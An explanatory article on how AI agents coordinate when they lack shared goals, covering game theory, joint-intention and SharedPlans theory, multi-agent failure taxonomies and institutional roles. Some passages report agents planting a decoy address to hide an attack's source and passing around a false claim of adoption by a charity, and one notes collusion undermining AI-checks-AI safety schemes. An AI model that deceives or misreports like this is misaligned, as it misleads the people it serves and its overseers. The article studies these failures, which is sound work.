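# Coordinating AI agents that do not share goals or values

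## What it means for AI agents to have no common goal

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps in pursuit of a goal. These agents increasingly deal with one another, as when a purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent or self-driving cars from rival manufacturers share a road. When agents serve different owners or want different things, nobody can assume they will help each other. Researchers in multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science that took shape in the 1980s and 1990s, study how such a group can work together through defined roles, protocols, incentives and enforced rules. The difficulty depends a good deal on the kind of disagreement between the agents.

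Most agents act on behalf of a person, group or other entity, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a "principal". A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about, whether a principal assigned it or the agent acquired it in training. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes a goal more precisely as the set of all states of the world that satisfy it. For example, a commuter whose goal is to be at work can drive, cycle or take a taxi. The car ends up at work if the commuter drives and at home otherwise, but all of these end states satisfy the goal. Two goals therefore conflict outright only if no reachable state satisfies both.

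A value is a standard by which an agent ranks outcomes or actions across many tasks, so it lasts longer than a goal. An agent's goal might be to get a seat on Tuesday's train. If the agent also prefers honesty to saving money, that preference carries over to its next task. Coordination means fitting actions together when the result of one depends on another. Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), define it as managing dependencies among activities. Neither definition of coordination mentions a shared goal.

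### Two agents, three games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can compactly describe how far two agents' wishes agree. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a normal-form game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number (a payoff) to every combination of actions. All players choose once, at the same time. In the tables below, Agent 1 picks the row, Agent 2 picks the column, and Agent 1's payoff comes first.

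Suppose each agent writes half of a dataset, and the halves merge only if both use the same file format, CSV or JSON.

| | Agent 2: CSV | Agent 2: JSON |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: CSV** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: JSON** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a common-interest game, because both agents rank the outcomes in the same order (here their payoffs are equal in every cell). If Agent 2 writes CSV, Agent 1 gets 1 from CSV and 0 from JSON, so it has no reason to switch, and the same goes for Agent 2. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own. CSV/CSV and JSON/JSON are both equilibria, and the table gives no reason to choose one over the other. If each agent flips a coin, their formats will differ half the time. They can avoid this with one message in which Agent 1 announces a format and Agent 2 follows, since neither gains by lying or deviating.

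Competent agents can still fail without the message. Hammond's group trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, where drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are several generations old and the experiment was small, but the failures came from a clash between two sensible habits rather than a lack of skill.

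Now suppose each agent can check the other's half of the data for errors. Checking leaves the checker worse off by 1 and the other agent better off by 2. If neither checks, each has 1.

| | Agent 2: cooperate (check) | Agent 2: defect (skip) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: cooperate (check)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1: defect (skip)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Agent 2 defects, Agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Agent 1 does better by defecting either way, and Agent 2 faces the same payoffs. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer to cooperate and get 2 each. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Talking first does not help, because each agent would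 gain by breaking a promise to cooperate.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave language models a prisoner's dilemma with these same payoffs, along with three other social dilemmas. The recent models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its choices in most of the games. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the result mainly establishes that newer models see the incentive and follow it. (Repeated play, contracts and other changes to the game can make cooperation pay, as a later section explains.)

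The payoffs in such a table already include everything the agent cares about. If both agents cared about the total instead of their own share, the cells would read 4, 4 and 3, 3 in the top row and 3, 3 and 2, 2 in the bottom row. Cooperating would then be the better choice whatever the other agent did, and there would be no dilemma, even though the work and its costs were the same. Without a common goal, each agent in this example gets half of what it could have had.

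The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the agents' rankings of the outcomes agree in part and conflict in part. Other mixed-motive games are less harsh. In the file-format example, suppose Agent 1's owner already uses CSV and Agent 2's owner uses JSON. Matching on CSV might give Agent 1 a payoff of 2 and Agent 2 a payoff of 1, matching on JSON might reverse those payoffs, and a mismatch might give both agents nothing. Both matches are still equilibria, so an agreement on either format will hold once the agents reach it, but each agent now has a reason to hold out for its own format.

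For the purely opposed case, suppose Agent 1 wants to read data that Agent 2 wants to hide from it. Agent 2 must publish in one of the two formats, and Agent 1 has time to load a reader for only one.

| | Agent 2: CSV | Agent 2: JSON |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: CSV** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent 1: JSON** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell sum to zero, and the loser in each cell would have done better by choosing differently, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both agents randomise. If Agent 2 publishes in CSV with probability *p*, Agent 1 can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from loading the CSV reader and 1 − 2*p* from loading the JSON reader. Unless *p* is ½, one of these is positive, and Agent 1 can gain by choosing that reader. At ½, Agent 1 can expect 0 from either reader. By the same reasoning, Agent 1 also randomises evenly. No deal can make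 both agents better off, since one agent's gain is the other's loss.

The opposed game is in one respect the easiest to build an agent for. Flipping a fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent, and an agent can't expect more than that against a competent one. In the file-format game, where both agents want to match, a coin flip guarantees an expected payoff of only ½, half the payoff of a match. To do better, an agent has to know what its partner will choose.

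### What "no common goal" can mean

Sometimes agents have different goals only because the principal they all work for has given them different tasks. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) describes robots building a space station. They share the goal of finishing the station, but each has its own job, and their plans conflict when fuel runs low or parts drift away. In such cases the principal can say which job matters more, but an agent's instructions rarely contain the principal's full ranking, so the agents may still need a way to settle conflicts among themselves.

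Agents with different principals have no common authority to appeal to. Rosenschein and Genesereth give the example of an automated secretary that must agree on a schedule with another secretary while properly representing its owner's wishes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, expect the same situation on roads and in power grids, where utilities and households that generate their own electricity will each run energy-management systems. Making every agent more faithful to its principal does not remove the problem. Hammond and colleagues point out that if two principals have diverging interests, agents perfectly aligned with them will too.

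Faithfulness to a principal is also a skill, and an agent can fail at it in more than one way. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a 75-item benchmark in which an agent takes instructions from its principal in one channel and, in another, talks to a counterparty that probes for information and presses for concessions. The agent has to resist this pressure without becoming so guarded that it refuses when its own principal asks it to cooperate. A single agent can also face conflicting goals. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) covers the case of one agent serving several users, each with a separate utility function, where an action that helps one user harms another.

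Agents with the same task can still differ in their underlying values. Li, Liu and colleagues ask whether a delivery robot should put speed ahead of safety on a pavement it shares with people. Two robots with the same owner and the same parcels could choose differently if their training gave them different standards. New instructions can replace a task, but a difference in values may persist in the next one. Such differences are also hard to diagnose from behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o identified the best action and then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable", so its frequent cooperation in the social dilemmas may reflect confusion more than kinder values.

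Directly opposed aims are the extreme case, and probably a rare one. Hammond's group judges that the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed in the vast majority of real strategic interactions. Rosenschein and Genesereth note that even autonomous vehicles on opposite sides of a battlefield may both gain by avoiding combat for a while. Agents with opposed aims can also have the same principal, as when a company trains a defending agent against an attacking one.

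### Same outcome, different reasons

Agents can want the same outcome without sharing a goal. In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, a husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and his wife wants to drive to a baseball game. When she takes the car, she also clears the garage for him. Neither needs to care about, or even know of, the other's plan.

Conversely, agents can have goals that sound identical but conflict. If two agents both want to win the same prize, only one can succeed. Hammond and colleagues describe such preferences as symmetric rather than identical. Agents have a common interest in the strict sense only if they are teammates who win or lose together.

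Agents built on the same model do not necessarily share a goal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's model Claude traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they would sell or buy and at what price, and the answers shaped the standing instructions for that person's agent. In the run whose trades people carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent asked about $75 for a worn folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. Both copies had an interest in making a trade, but their aims on price were opposed, since each dollar the buyer saved was a dollar the seller lost.

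Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its results once the researchers controlled for the asking price. The conflict therefore seems to have come from what people wanted and the prices they named, rather than from instructions to bargain hard. Competition in this market was mild, though, because the participants were colleagues and Anthropic had given each of them $100 to spend.

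### The members' goals and the system's purpose

Anthropic wanted to learn how trade between AI agents might work, but none of those agents needed to share that goal. A system's designer has a purpose for it, and its members may have quite different goals. Durfee and Rosenschein, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994), ask at what level goals must be common for a group to count as sharing them. Contestants may all want the contest to happen while disagreeing completely about who should win. Negotiators on two sides of a labour dispute may share only the wish for a contract. The gap is even wider in a market, where the designer may want goods to reach the people who value them most and every trader may just want a bargain.

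A group's good or bad behaviour is weak evidence about whether its members share a goal. Durfee and Rosenschein argue that an observer cannot tell from conduct alone. Their example is the Contract Net, a protocol in which an agent announces a task, others bid by honestly stating how well they could do it, and the best bidder gets the work. Even though all the agents are willing to help, an important task can go unclaimed because the one suitable agent is busy with a job that others could have done.

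This is why the paper separates the properties of agents, such as whether they share preferences, from the properties of the system. System properties can be internal, like honesty and fair access to resources, or external, like producing an answer on time. A designer who cannot choose what the agents want may still be able to secure some system properties through the rules.

### From one owner to many

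Distributed AI, as researchers called the field in the 1980s, mostly split one organisation's problem among several programs, so early work had little reason to consider conflicting goals. In one well-known testbed, sensor nodes each mapped the vehicles in their own area and merged the results into a single map. Rosenschein and Genesereth observed in 1985 that virtually everyone in the field assumed agents had identical or non-conflicting goals. They called this the benevolent agent assumption, dropped it, and modelled agents that make binding promises to each other because each expects to gain.

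In 1994 Durfee and Rosenschein described two research programmes. Distributed problem solving assumed that agents would behave well and tested them against lost messages and broken nodes. Multi-agent systems research, as they narrowly defined it, let agents' preferences vary and looked for conditions under which self-interested agents would choose to behave well. Two years later Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied machines "programmed by different entities to pursue differing goals", and set out to design the rules of negotiation rather than the negotiators. Research on agents was an established field by then, according to a short history in *Fetch.ai* (2025).

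Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to agents built on language models. In *The Age of AI Societies*, Jennings (2026), a veteran of the field, argues that the science underlying the new technology is not itself new. Li and colleagues think the older frameworks rely too heavily on fixed objectives and predefined rules, and propose agents that adjust their own goals in response to their peers. That might work where someone can require it of every agent. Hammond's group doubt that modifying agents' objectives will help much when self-interested companies build the agents independently, and this independence is what makes the problem hard.

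### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the ways a group can fail according to what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together well, for example when one writes CSV and the other JSON. Conflict, defined broadly, is any mixed-motive outcome in which some agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma (the 1, 1 cell), and a city in which every diner's AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant and cancels later. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, typically because it comes at the expense of outsiders. The scheme has no separate category for agents with purely opposed goals, since they have no joint gain to miss.

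You can't tell from the payoffs alone whether cooperation between agents is a success or collusion. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The 2, 2 cell is still the best joint result for the sellers, but their customers pay more, and the market's designer wanted 1, 1. The same worry applies to safety schemes in which one AI system checks another, because the check depends on the two not working together.

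Hammond et al. expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they stem from what the agents are trying to achieve, and more capable agents will be better at achieving it.

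## What a shared goal adds to a team of agents

A shared goal gives each agent a reason to care how the whole job turns out, including the parts that belong to others. It does not coordinate the agents by itself, because they can still pick mismatched file formats or block an ambulance. Around 1990, researchers began to work out what follows from having a reason to care about the whole job, mostly using examples of people driving and cooking. Their accounts make it fairly clear what a group loses when its members want different things.

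### Joint intention

Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but Cohen and Levesque would not call that teamwork. Their paper *Teamwork* (1991) contrasts it with a group of drivers who decide to travel as a convoy. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) works through an example of a two-car convoy, in which driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home.

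Suppose driver A is leading driver B home. It isn't enough for each driver to intend to do this as long as the other does, and for both to know it. If A realises halfway that they don't know where B lives, A has to give up the intention, and nothing stops A from speeding off without a word. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. Even if both drivers are considerate, B may be afraid to pull over in case A misreads it.

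To fix this, Levesque and colleagues start with a single agent. It has a persistent goal *p* if it believes *p* is false, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true or never will be. It may also drop the goal if its reason for having it no longer holds. This definition can't be extended to two agents just by replacing belief with mutual belief, where both believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. If one agent privately learns that *p* is impossible, it must drop the goal, but its partner does not yet know enough to do the same.

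The solution is a "weak goal". An agent has a weak goal *p* relative to a partner in any one of these cases:

- It does not believe *p* is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- It believes *p* is true, and wants this to be mutually believed.
- It believes *p* will never be true, and wants this to be mutually believed.

Two agents are jointly committed to *p* if they mutually believe that *p* is false and that they both want it to become true, and if each keeps at least a weak goal until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or no longer needed. An agent that privately discovers that *p* is achieved or impossible therefore still has the goal of telling its partner. In the convoy, B has to signal when it recognises the way home, and until it does, A assumes that B is still following.

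A joint intention is a joint commitment by two agents to perform an action together, mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. Neither agent will knowingly make the other's part impossible. If one does its part and sees the other struggling, it will want to redo its own part so that the joint action succeeds. It may also refuse to do its part if the other's has become impossible, since doing one part alone may be pointless, as with lifting one end of a piano.

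These commitments can waste effort, since an agent may go on working while its partner is on the way to call the job off. Levesque and colleagues think this is rational because the partner is committed to bringing the news, whereas a team whose members quit at the first doubt would fall apart. Joint commitment also requires trust. If one agent is suspicious of the other's goals, they have no joint commitment, even if the other thinks they do. The theory offers no way to detect deception.

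### SharedPlans and the cost of helping

Both convoy drivers know the whole plan at the start, which is unusual. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) covers plans that are still incomplete and that no participant knows in full. In its main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Kate may not yet have chosen a recipe, and Dan does not need to know which one she chooses.

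The SharedPlans theory requires the group to mutually believe in at least a partial recipe for the joint action. The person or subgroup responsible for each part must make a plan for it. Each member must also intend that the joint action be done and that the others succeed in their parts.

This last requirement depends on a distinction between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something be the case. Dan intends to make the lasagna, so he has to work out how. Kate only intends that Dan be able to make it, so she doesn't plan how, but she can't knowingly adopt a plan that conflicts with his. If they own only one lasagna pan and her spinach squares need it too, she has to pick another appetizer. When they make the dessert, the same kind of intention leads her to help Dan when his egg whites won't whip and to leave the mixer free when he needs it.

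Even when agents share a goal, helping is not always worthwhile. *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) gives the example of Alice, who is cooking the main course when she learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. Bob is making the appetizer, and she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it contains mushrooms. Finding him takes time and may ruin her own dish. Suppose a mushroom appetizer would lower the dinner's value by 10 points and the interruption would lower it by 2. The expected benefit of telling Bob is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, which is more than 2, so she should tell him. If the chance of mushrooms were only 0.1, the expected benefit would be 1 point, and she should keep cooking.

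Kamar and colleagues used Colored Trails, a game-like platform for studying group decisions, to test agents that make this calculation. They varied the penalty for helping and how much the agents knew about the world and each other. These agents did better in every configuration than agents following fixed logical rules about when to help. The experiments assumed that agents tell the truth and maximise an agreed utility for the group, so the results don't show whether agents without a shared goal would help each other.

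### One reward or several

In machine learning, researchers usually express a team's goal as a single number to maximise. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard model, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents, a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each agent
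- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agents act
- an observation function, which gives the probability of what each agent then sees
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), which gives the whole team one number for taking the joint action *a* in state *s*
- a fixed number of steps, or a discount factor *γ* that makes later rewards count for less.

Each agent must choose its actions from its own history, because it cannot see what the others see. A joint policy *π* gives each agent a rule for making these choices. The team's goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward, *J*(*π*) = E[Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> *R*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*)], where *t* counts the steps.

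If each agent *i* has its own reward function *R<sub>i</sub>*, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. The rest of the model stays the same, but each agent now has its own total *J<sub>i</sub>*(*π*), so the joint policies may rank differently for different agents. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a best joint policy exists when the agents share one reward, but only equilibria exist when their rewards differ.

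Suppose two robots are carrying a crate to a truck, which is equally likely to be at the north or south loading bay. Each robot has a sensor that identifies the right bay with probability 0.8, independently of the other's. The crate arrives only if both robots head for the same bay, and the team gets a reward of 1 if the truck is there. If each robot follows its own sensor, they succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If Robot 1 announces its reading and both follow it, they succeed with probability 0.8. Robot 1 has no reason to lie, because both robots lose the same reward if the crate misses the truck.

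Suppose Robot 1's owner runs the north bay and earns 1 for every crate left there, whether or not the truck is there. Robot 2's owner still earns 1 only if the crate reaches the truck. If both robots follow Robot 1's honest reading, Robot 1 can expect 0.5 and Robot 2 can expect 0.8. If both always go north, Robot 1 gets 1 and Robot 2 can expect 0.5, so neither policy is best for both. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium either, since Robot 1 gains by announcing "north" every time and going there. Robot 2 then does best to go north too, for an expected 0.5, because relying on its own sensor would bring it only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. As a result, neither robot's choice depends on the sensors.

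Even if a best joint policy exists, it may be very hard to find. Kamar and colleagues point out that any agent might need to help any other, so a joint policy that covers every case grows exponentially with the agents' history of observations. This is one reason plans and commitments are still useful to a team with a single reward.

### What separate rewards take away

The loading-bay example shows how agents without a shared goal can lose a reason to report truthfully. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from experiments with language-model agents that each served a different principal. In one security scenario, an agent had a private memo with instructions to cover up the source of an attack. Even after another agent sent it proof of the attacker's real address, it put a decoy address on record. The memo gave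 it a reason to do so that a teammate would not have had.

Agents with separate rewards also lose their reason to handle problems that nobody foresaw. If Alice and Bob were caterers paid only for their own dishes, the mushroom allergy would be just as dangerous to the guest, but Alice would lose nothing if an appetizer were spoiled, and she would still lose 2 points for finding Bob.

A shared goal also gives an agent a reason to help a struggling partner. Suppose two agents have each prepared half of a dataset, and one then finds that its software can't read the other's CSV file. A teammate would convert its half to JSON, even though it had already done its part of the plan. An agent whose principal is paid on delivery of a CSV file would have no such reason to convert it, because it has already met its own goal.

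Finally, without a shared goal, an agent may have no reason to stop when its work becomes pointless. An agent cleaning data for a client might learn that the client has cancelled the product the data was for. If it shared the client's goal, it would stop and pass on the news. But if it serves only its own principal, who charges by the file, the principal earns more when the agent carries on and says nothing.

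A contract can restore some of these reasons, for instance by paying for early notice or penalising false reports. But someone has to anticipate each case, and few catering contracts specify who should pass on information about an ingredient such as mushrooms, or to whom.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

An agent that has a reason to help its team may still fail to notice what the team needs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests this with groups of Claude agents that share a task. In the largest experiment, the researchers asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Every swarm ran for 12 hours on one of five models.

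Some swarms had a prompt that told the agents to form teams and work together. Another prompt prescribed the kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all three produced bad games, which did not run at human speed and had inscrutable interfaces. The agents in each swarm already had the same task, and naming roles was not enough to fix the team.

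The models did differ in how they worked together. To add code to the shared project, an agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that has to be merged with everyone else's work. Anthropic tracked what fraction of pull requests were merged and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, and the fraction fell steeply in larger swarms | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
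| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, as agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In the 80-agent swarms, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and they closed few of them. The agents abandoned work because it clashed with other agents' work for the same purpose. Unlike the agents that Anthropic gave incompatible goals, they were not sabotaging one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the clashes mainly by not collaborating, which is a sensible way to divide some projects. Neither measure captures the quality of the result, so Sonnet 5's numbers are evidence of smoother joint work, but not of a better game.

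Coordination was easier when the agents depended less on one another. Anthropic also had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a task in which one agent's missed bug does not break another's work. The Mythos Preview swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the swarm's flaws were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents, and within those directories the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. They found only 12 of the same flaws, so the swarm's freedom to choose where to search seems to have helped.

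Anthropic's hidden-profile test isolates how well agents share information. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties to buy, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, but decisive facts in favor of the right one were each known to only one agent. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 and 17–36% of the time with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

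The agents could therefore reason well enough to get the answer, and none of them had a motive to hide anything. Yet with most of the models, the group did worse than a coin flip would have. Anthropic compares this to a pattern in human groups, where people do not mention what only they know, or do not press the point once a consensus has formed. Mythos 5's score suggests that more capable models will narrow the gap, though 15% is still a high failure rate for a question that one informed agent almost never gets wrong.

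Longer projects go wrong in ways that a vote cannot measure. In the AI Village, an ongoing project, agents built on different models pursue a shared goal for one to three weeks at a time. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the agents planning a scavenger hunt for humans. They praised each other's ideas and within five minutes had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones, and the project collapsed.

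In another project, meant to reduce global poverty, the agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The charity Heifer International politely turned it down. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and eventually told prospective users that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million people. The episode shows that agents with the same goal can pass a false report around until they all rely on it. The Village is not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from it how common such episodes are.

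### Failure taxonomies since 2025

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They studied recorded runs of multi-agent language-model systems, counting a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its task. Three annotators independently labelled 15 of the runs and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The authors then had a language model label runs at larger scale. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

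- system design, such as ignoring the task's instructions or repeating steps
- inter-agent misalignment, such as failing to ask for clarification or disregarding another agent's input
- task verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

In MAST, "misalignment" means a breakdown in communication. The agents in each system worked for one principal on one task, so MAST is largely a catalogue of failures in teams with a shared goal.

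Later studies have found the verification category especially important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' runs and found that verification failures strongly predicted task failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ways of organising agents to make forecasts. In one case, agents criticised each other's answers and a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

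*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub and found that 63% were of types missing from MAST. The study covers problems in building and maintaining these systems as well as running them, but it found that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that serve different principals. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own private files, credentials and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. The principals' interests were compatible in some scenarios and conflicted in others. The researchers found 20 kinds of failure, but they relied heavily on automated labelling and make no claims about how often each kind occurs.

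Many of these failures can occur without a conflict of interest. In cooperative legal tasks, the lead agent's contact with its peers depended mostly on whether its instructions mentioned that they held the missing documents. One agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although a peer it had never contacted had the file. Other agents kept asking for material after being told it was unavailable, and some teams got stuck in these loops and never submitted anything.

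No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. These claims were checked only where the protocol required it, for instance by automatically comparing two results. When a teammate makes a false claim that nobody checks, it is usually an honest mistake, but Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an agent on the other side of a deal sometimes makes claims strategically.

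## Roles that work whoever fills them

One way to get agents to check each other's claims is to make checking part of somebody's job. A role is a job described without saying who does it. It consists of:

- duties, the things its holder must do
- permissions, the things its holder may do
- powers, the acts by which its holder changes what other agents must or may do
- inputs and outputs, meaning what the holder should receive and what it has to hand over.

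An agent that approves a company's purchases, for example, has a duty to compare each request with the budget, and permission to read the accounts. Its inputs are purchase requests, and its output is a yes or no with a reason. It also has a power, because its "yes" obliges another agent to pay.

The distinction between duties and powers comes from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Boer and Sileno point out in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018, revised 2026) that computer security tends to blur it. A user without permission to write to a file can't write to it, whereas a person without permission to smoke can still light a cigarette. Similarly, a company's approving agent can still send money after being told not to, unless it has no access to the bank account.

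A role is also different from a persona. The prompt "You are a sceptical accountant" may change how a model writes, but it doesn't let the model stop a payment. In Anthropic's swarms, prompts that named teams or a CEO changed little. A skill is something an agent can do, such as reading invoices, and agents with the same skill can hold different roles. Agents can also hold the same role while having different goals. Two approvers have the same duties even though one might want to cut spending and the other might want to please the head of sales.

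### A formal model

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, give a formal model in which the rules and the agents are completely separate. They define an institution as a tuple ⟨*Arts*, *Roles*, *Acts*, *Norms*⟩, where *Arts* are artifacts, the things that the roles act on. In their example of a trading institution, the roles are Buyer and Seller, the acts include Pay and GiveGoods, and the artifacts are PayForm (a means of payment) and Goods. There are three types of norm:

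- Obligation norms require an act, as in must(Buyer, Pay, PayForm).
- Modal norms restrict how, where or when acts happen. For example, the buyer has to pay before receiving the goods.
- A cardinality norm sets the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role, here exactly one buyer and one seller.

None of this mentions actual agents, which are listed in a separate description called the domain, along with physical objects, behaviours, and variables that track what is happening. The domain also includes a set *F* of affordances, each a triple (*a*, *b*, *o*) meaning that agent *a* can perform behaviour *b* with object *o*.

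A grounding connects the two descriptions by assigning agents to roles, behaviours to acts, and objects to artifacts. In the example, a small robot called Nao is the buyer and a person called Sally is the seller. Giving counts as paying when Nao does it with cash, and a battery counts as the goods.

A grounding is admissible if the number of agents in each role is within that role's limits and every agent can do what its role obliges it to do. An agent *a* can meet an obligation (*role*, *act*, *art*) if (*a*, *b*, *o*) is in *F* for some behaviour *b* assigned to the act and some object *o* assigned to the artifact. What then happens adheres to the institution if it satisfies every norm. Suppose Nao gives Sally cash. The exchange adheres if Sally gives Nao the battery, but not if she gives the cash back. The behaviours are the same in both cases, but cash does not count as goods.

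Tomic and colleagues also modelled a children's game in which a runner visits letters on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher gives chase. They first assigned the runner's role to a robot, then replaced it with a child by changing only that assignment. The catcher robot could follow another player but couldn't go to a particular spot, so it could not have been the runner. A role is therefore open to any agent able to perform it, and neither of the model's two tests refers to what the agent wants. However, the demonstration was small, and its players had no reason to cheat.

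### What organisational models add

Organisations have departments, and people often hold more than one role. Agent/Group/Role (AGR), an early organisational model, therefore adds groups. *Towards an ABM on Proactive Community Adaptation for Climate Change* (2025) explains that agents in AGR can communicate only within a group they share, and that the model places no constraints on their mental states. An agent can link two groups by having a role in each. In a bank's call centre described in *From Organisational Structure to Organisational Behaviour Formalisation* (2021), the receptionist in the client-service group is also the distributor in another group, which passes requests to local branches.

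MOISE+ adds a description of the work. According to *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems* (2010), its specification of an organisation has a structural part (roles and groups), a functional part (the work itself) and a deontic part (who must or may do which part of the work). It groups goals into "missions" and can oblige whoever holds a role to complete a mission by a certain time. According to *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it also lists which roles one agent may hold at the same time.

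OperA, another such model, adds a "social contract" that ties a particular agent to a role. The contract is useful when agents have different owners, because it records what each newcomer has agreed to do.

### The courtroom

In a criminal trial, the prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer wants an acquittal. The judge may care most about procedure, and some jurors would rather not be there. They still produce a verdict because each role uses what the others provide. The prosecutor must prove the charge with evidence, the defence challenges that evidence, the judge decides what the jury may hear, and the jury decides whether the charge has been proved. The court then acts on the verdict even if the losing side disagrees with it.

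Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe judge, attorney and jury as roles that do not depend on who fills them, and propose building institutions for AI agents in the same way. Their paper is an essay and does not test the idea.

The lawyers' roles are opposed on purpose. Boer and Sileno draw on psychological research by Mercier and Sperber, who found that people gather evidence selectively when arguing for a claim but are good at spotting weak arguments against their own side. A trial uses both tendencies. If the two lawyers wanted the same verdict, neither would have much reason to look for weaknesses in the case for it, so a shared goal could make this kind of work worse.

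The roles ensure that a trial ends in a verdict, but not that the verdict is correct. Courts rarely find out how often they are right. Researchers who stage trials between AI systems can measure this by choosing questions with known answers.

### AI debate before a judge

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an able opponent is looking for flaws.

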